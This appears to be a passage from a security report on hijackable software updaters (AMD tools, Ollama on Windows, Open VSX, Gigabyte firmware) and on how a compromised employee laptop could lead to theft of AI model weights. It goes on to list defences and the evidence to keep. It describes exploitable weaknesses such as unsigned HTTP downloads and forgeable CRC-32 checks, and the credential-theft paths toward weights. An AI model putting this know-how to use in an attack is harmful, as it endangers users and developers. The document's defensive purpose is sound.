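Programs that update themselves outside a package manager are easy to overlook. In January 2026, a console window kept appearing on a researcher's new gaming computer, and he traced it to an updater from the chipmaker AMD. MrBruh reports in *The RCE that AMD wouldn't fix* that the updater fetched its manifest over HTTPS, but the download links in the manifest used unencrypted HTTP. The updater ran the downloaded program without checking a signature, so an interceptor could replace the program without altering the manifest.

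The researcher reported the flaw on 6 February. The company that handles AMD's reward programme closed the report the same day because the programme excludes interception attacks. This exclusion discourages researchers from reporting the kind of flaw that PlushDaemon and Blackwood exploit. He published his findings, and within a day AMD reopened the case and asked him to take the post down until it had a fix.

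AMD (2026) lists three affected tools, all optional, and no graphics drivers:

| Tool | First fixed version | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen Master, for adjusting processors | 2.14.3 | 13 March 2026 |
| µProf, for measuring how programs perform | 5.3 | 12 May 2026 |
| AMD Management Console | 14.0.0 | 29 May 2026 |

MrBruh complains that AMD took about four months to change some web addresses from http to https. That is fair for the full set of fixes, since AMD published its bulletin on 9 June, but AMD released the fixed version of Ryzen Master five weeks after his report.

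AMD told him that Ryzen Master now uses HTTPS and verifies signatures. He confirmed the HTTPS but found only a CRC-32 check, a short checksum for catching transmission errors. An attacker can make a malicious file match any CRC-32 value by adjusting four bytes, so the check does not protect against forgery. By his account, the new version relies on HTTPS alone, and AMD still needs to add a signature check.

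The old updater may not have been exploitable in practice. AMD had moved its list of software to a new address, and MrBruh says the updater crashed or froze when the old address redirected it there. The same fault would prevent an installed copy from getting the fix, so owners should uninstall the old tools and download new versions from AMD's website.

### Ollama, editor extensions and firmware

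Ollama's Windows version did not check its own updates, although Ollama checks the digests of the models it downloads. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, found that the function meant to verify an update always reported success. Ollama installs updates silently, so the user would not notice a malicious one.

A second flaw resembles the one Citizen Lab found in QQ Browser ten years earlier. Ollama built the name of the saved file from a value in the server's reply without removing directory paths. An attacker could therefore put a program in the Windows Startup folder, where it would run at every login.

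To use either flaw, an attacker has to control the reply to Ollama's update request, for instance by compromising Ollama's servers or using a false certificate. Hacking a home router is not enough, but an attacker who also obtained a false certificate, as in the Virtualizor hijack, would face no further check on the affected version. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* reports that the Mac version checks signatures properly.

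The security company Striga reported the flaws in January 2026 and received one acknowledgement but no further reply. CERT Polska confirmed that versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 are vulnerable, and Striga found the same code in versions up to 0.22.0. Version 0.23.0, the newest when Help Net Security reported on the flaws, had no fix either. Anyone who uses Ollama on Windows should look for a later release with a stated fix for these flaws. Until then, they can turn off automatic downloads in the settings, remove Ollama's shortcut from the Startup folder, and install new versions by hand after checking the signature.

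Code editors update their extensions as well as themselves. An extension can usually read everything the user can, and many coding assistants are extensions. Editors derived from Microsoft's VS Code often get extensions from a public collection called Open VSX. The security company Koi found that Open VSX's nightly publishing job ran code from the extensions with access to a secret token that could overwrite any extension in the collection. The safe design builds each extension in a process without access to the token. An interceptor could not have exploited this flaw from a victim's network. Neither HTTPS nor the collection's signature would have protected users from an attacker who did exploit it, because the malicious extension would have come from the real source.

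Firmware, the software built into a computer's hardware, can include its own updater. In 2023 the security company Eclypsium found that many Gigabyte motherboards placed an updater in Windows each time the computer started. The updater could download programs over unencrypted HTTP, and reinstalling Windows would not have removed it. Gigabyte released corrected firmware, and owners can switch the feature off in the motherboard's settings.

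### From a laptop to model weights

None of the reports on these groups describes a theft of model weights, but the first steps towards one are well documented. Implants such as MgBot copy browser cookies and saved passwords, which may let the attackers open the employee's mail, code repositories and cloud accounts from their own computers. Repositories often contain keys left in scripts or settings files. If one of those keys opens the storage where the company keeps its models, the attackers can download the weights without accessing the laptop again.

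OpenAI has experienced part of this sequence. In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of web development tools. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, two OpenAI employees' devices were infected, and the attackers took credentials from the company's internal code repositories. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* reports that no customer data or intellectual property was affected. OpenAI ended login sessions and replaced credentials and signing certificates, and Mac users had to update its apps. This was a supply-chain compromise because the malware came from the packages' own publishing process, but an attacker who hijacked an update on the same laptops would have gained similar initial access.

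A hardware-bound login interrupts the sequence early because the employee's key never leaves a security chip or a small USB device, so the attackers cannot copy it as they can a password. The login does not protect the cookie that the website issues afterwards. Protecting the cookie requires tying the session to a key in the laptop, so that a copied cookie fails on another machine. Microsoft recommends passkeys, a common form of key-based login, together with rules that block risky logins.

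Short sessions limit how long a stolen cookie works if it is not tied to a device. If sessions last 30 days and the theft happens at a random moment, the cookie works for another 15 days on average. With eight-hour sessions, it works for about four hours. An implant still on the laptop can steal the next cookie, so short sessions help mainly after somebody has found and removed the implant.

Neither control stops attackers who work through the infected laptop while the employee is logged in. The surest protection is to give the laptop no route to the weights. Staff who need access can use a separate computer with no mail, chat or ordinary web browsing. Connecting to that computer by remote desktop from the everyday laptop removes that protection, because an implant on the laptop can record the screen and keystrokes.

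In 2024, the research organisation RAND advised AI developers to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely controlled systems and to give fewer people access. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it required two people to approve access to weights, restricted which programs could run on staff computers, and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights.

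The last control relies on the size of the model weights. At one megabyte per second, copying out a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. However, Anthropic designed these protections mainly against capable attackers without state backing, and some of the groups that hijack updates may be state-backed.

### What to do first

Removing software with unsafe updates has the greatest effect, because it works wherever the attacker is. To find such software, an administrator can record plain HTTP requests from staff computers for a few weeks and list the programs that use them to download manifests, archives or installers. This will miss an updater like Ollama's, which uses HTTPS but doesn't check signatures, so the company also has to test whether important programs check them or ask the vendors.

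An employee who needs QQ or WPS Office can run it on a separate computer without work accounts. That computer also needs its own network, because an attacker could otherwise use a tool like Spellbinder to reach the other machines.

The next most useful measure is to allow only approved programs and sources. Windows and macOS can both block programs whose publisher is not on an approved list. On Windows, the rule has to cover libraries too, because ESET found that Blackwood used a genuine antivirus component to load a malicious library. The company can also limit editor extensions to approved ones and distribute approved updates from its own server.

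An always-on VPN connects a laptop to a company gateway and blocks other traffic when the tunnel is down. This prevents the home router, hotel network and local provider from tampering with updates. The update request still travels from the gateway to the vendor over the internet, where the gateway's provider or a BGP hijacker can intercept it. The VPN therefore moves the exposed part of the route to a location the company can choose and monitor, but it doesn't protect against a compromised vendor.

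A VPN can also leave gaps:

- Some companies send only internal traffic through the tunnel, so updates still go directly to the internet.
- A VPN that carries only IPv4 may leave IPv6 traffic exposed to Spellbinder.
- On hotel Wi-Fi, the laptop is outside the tunnel until the user has logged in to the network. It should allow nothing but the login page during that time.
- An intruder on the gateway could attack every employee who uses it, so the gateway needs prompt updates and close monitoring.

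The next step is to patch or replace routers, which closes the usual way into a home or branch office but does not stop an attacker at the internet provider. Administrators should include small-office routers, which central IT staff may never have seen.

Comparing DNS answers comes last because it only detects an attack. A program on staff laptops can look up common update domains and compare the answers with those from a server on another network. If they differ, an administrator still has to check who owns each address, as with dictionary.com, because a difference does not prove an attack. Checking only the laptop's DNS settings would reveal Forest Blizzard's method but miss EdgeStepper, which leaves them unchanged. Neither check would find Blackwood's forged updates, for which ESET saw no false DNS answers.

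### What to preserve when an update looks wrong

Evidence of an attack can disappear quickly. ManageEngine's software recorded the AOMEI attack on 28 May 2026, but by the time a customer raised it on 7 June, the malicious installer had deleted itself and VirusTotal had no file with its hash. Santharam and colleagues reconstructed the attack from the recorded chain of programs, file paths, signatures and commands. They later found a matching file by searching for its product name.

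| Evidence | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact time, with time zone | Which entry in the vendor's log to examine | Nobody writes it down |
| Record of which program started which file | The hijacked updater | The security software deletes old records |
| Installer and manifest | What the attackers sent | The malware or an antivirus program deletes them |
| Traffic recorded on both sides of the router | Where the false reply entered | The attack stops |
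| The laptop's memory | Malware that was never on the disk | Somebody shuts the laptop down |
| Router model, settings, logs and memory | Changed DNS servers or a network implant | Somebody restarts or resets the router |

The FBI asks people who report a router attack to include the type of device and its DHCP settings, which list the DNS servers the router assigns to other computers.

If the laptop has access to weights or other critical systems, the company should first suspend the laptop's accounts at once from a clean computer, even if this alerts the attackers. Someone can then record the network traffic while the attack may still be active, copy the laptop's memory, and disconnect it. The company should not reinstall the laptop or reset the router until the investigator has copied what they need.

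Passwords need changing even if antivirus software blocked the malware. In one attack in July, the intruders who compromised AOMEI also used an invisible pop-up to make computers send them hashes of Windows passwords, from which attackers can sometimes recover the passwords. Martin and Greig report that this could work even where the malware was blocked.
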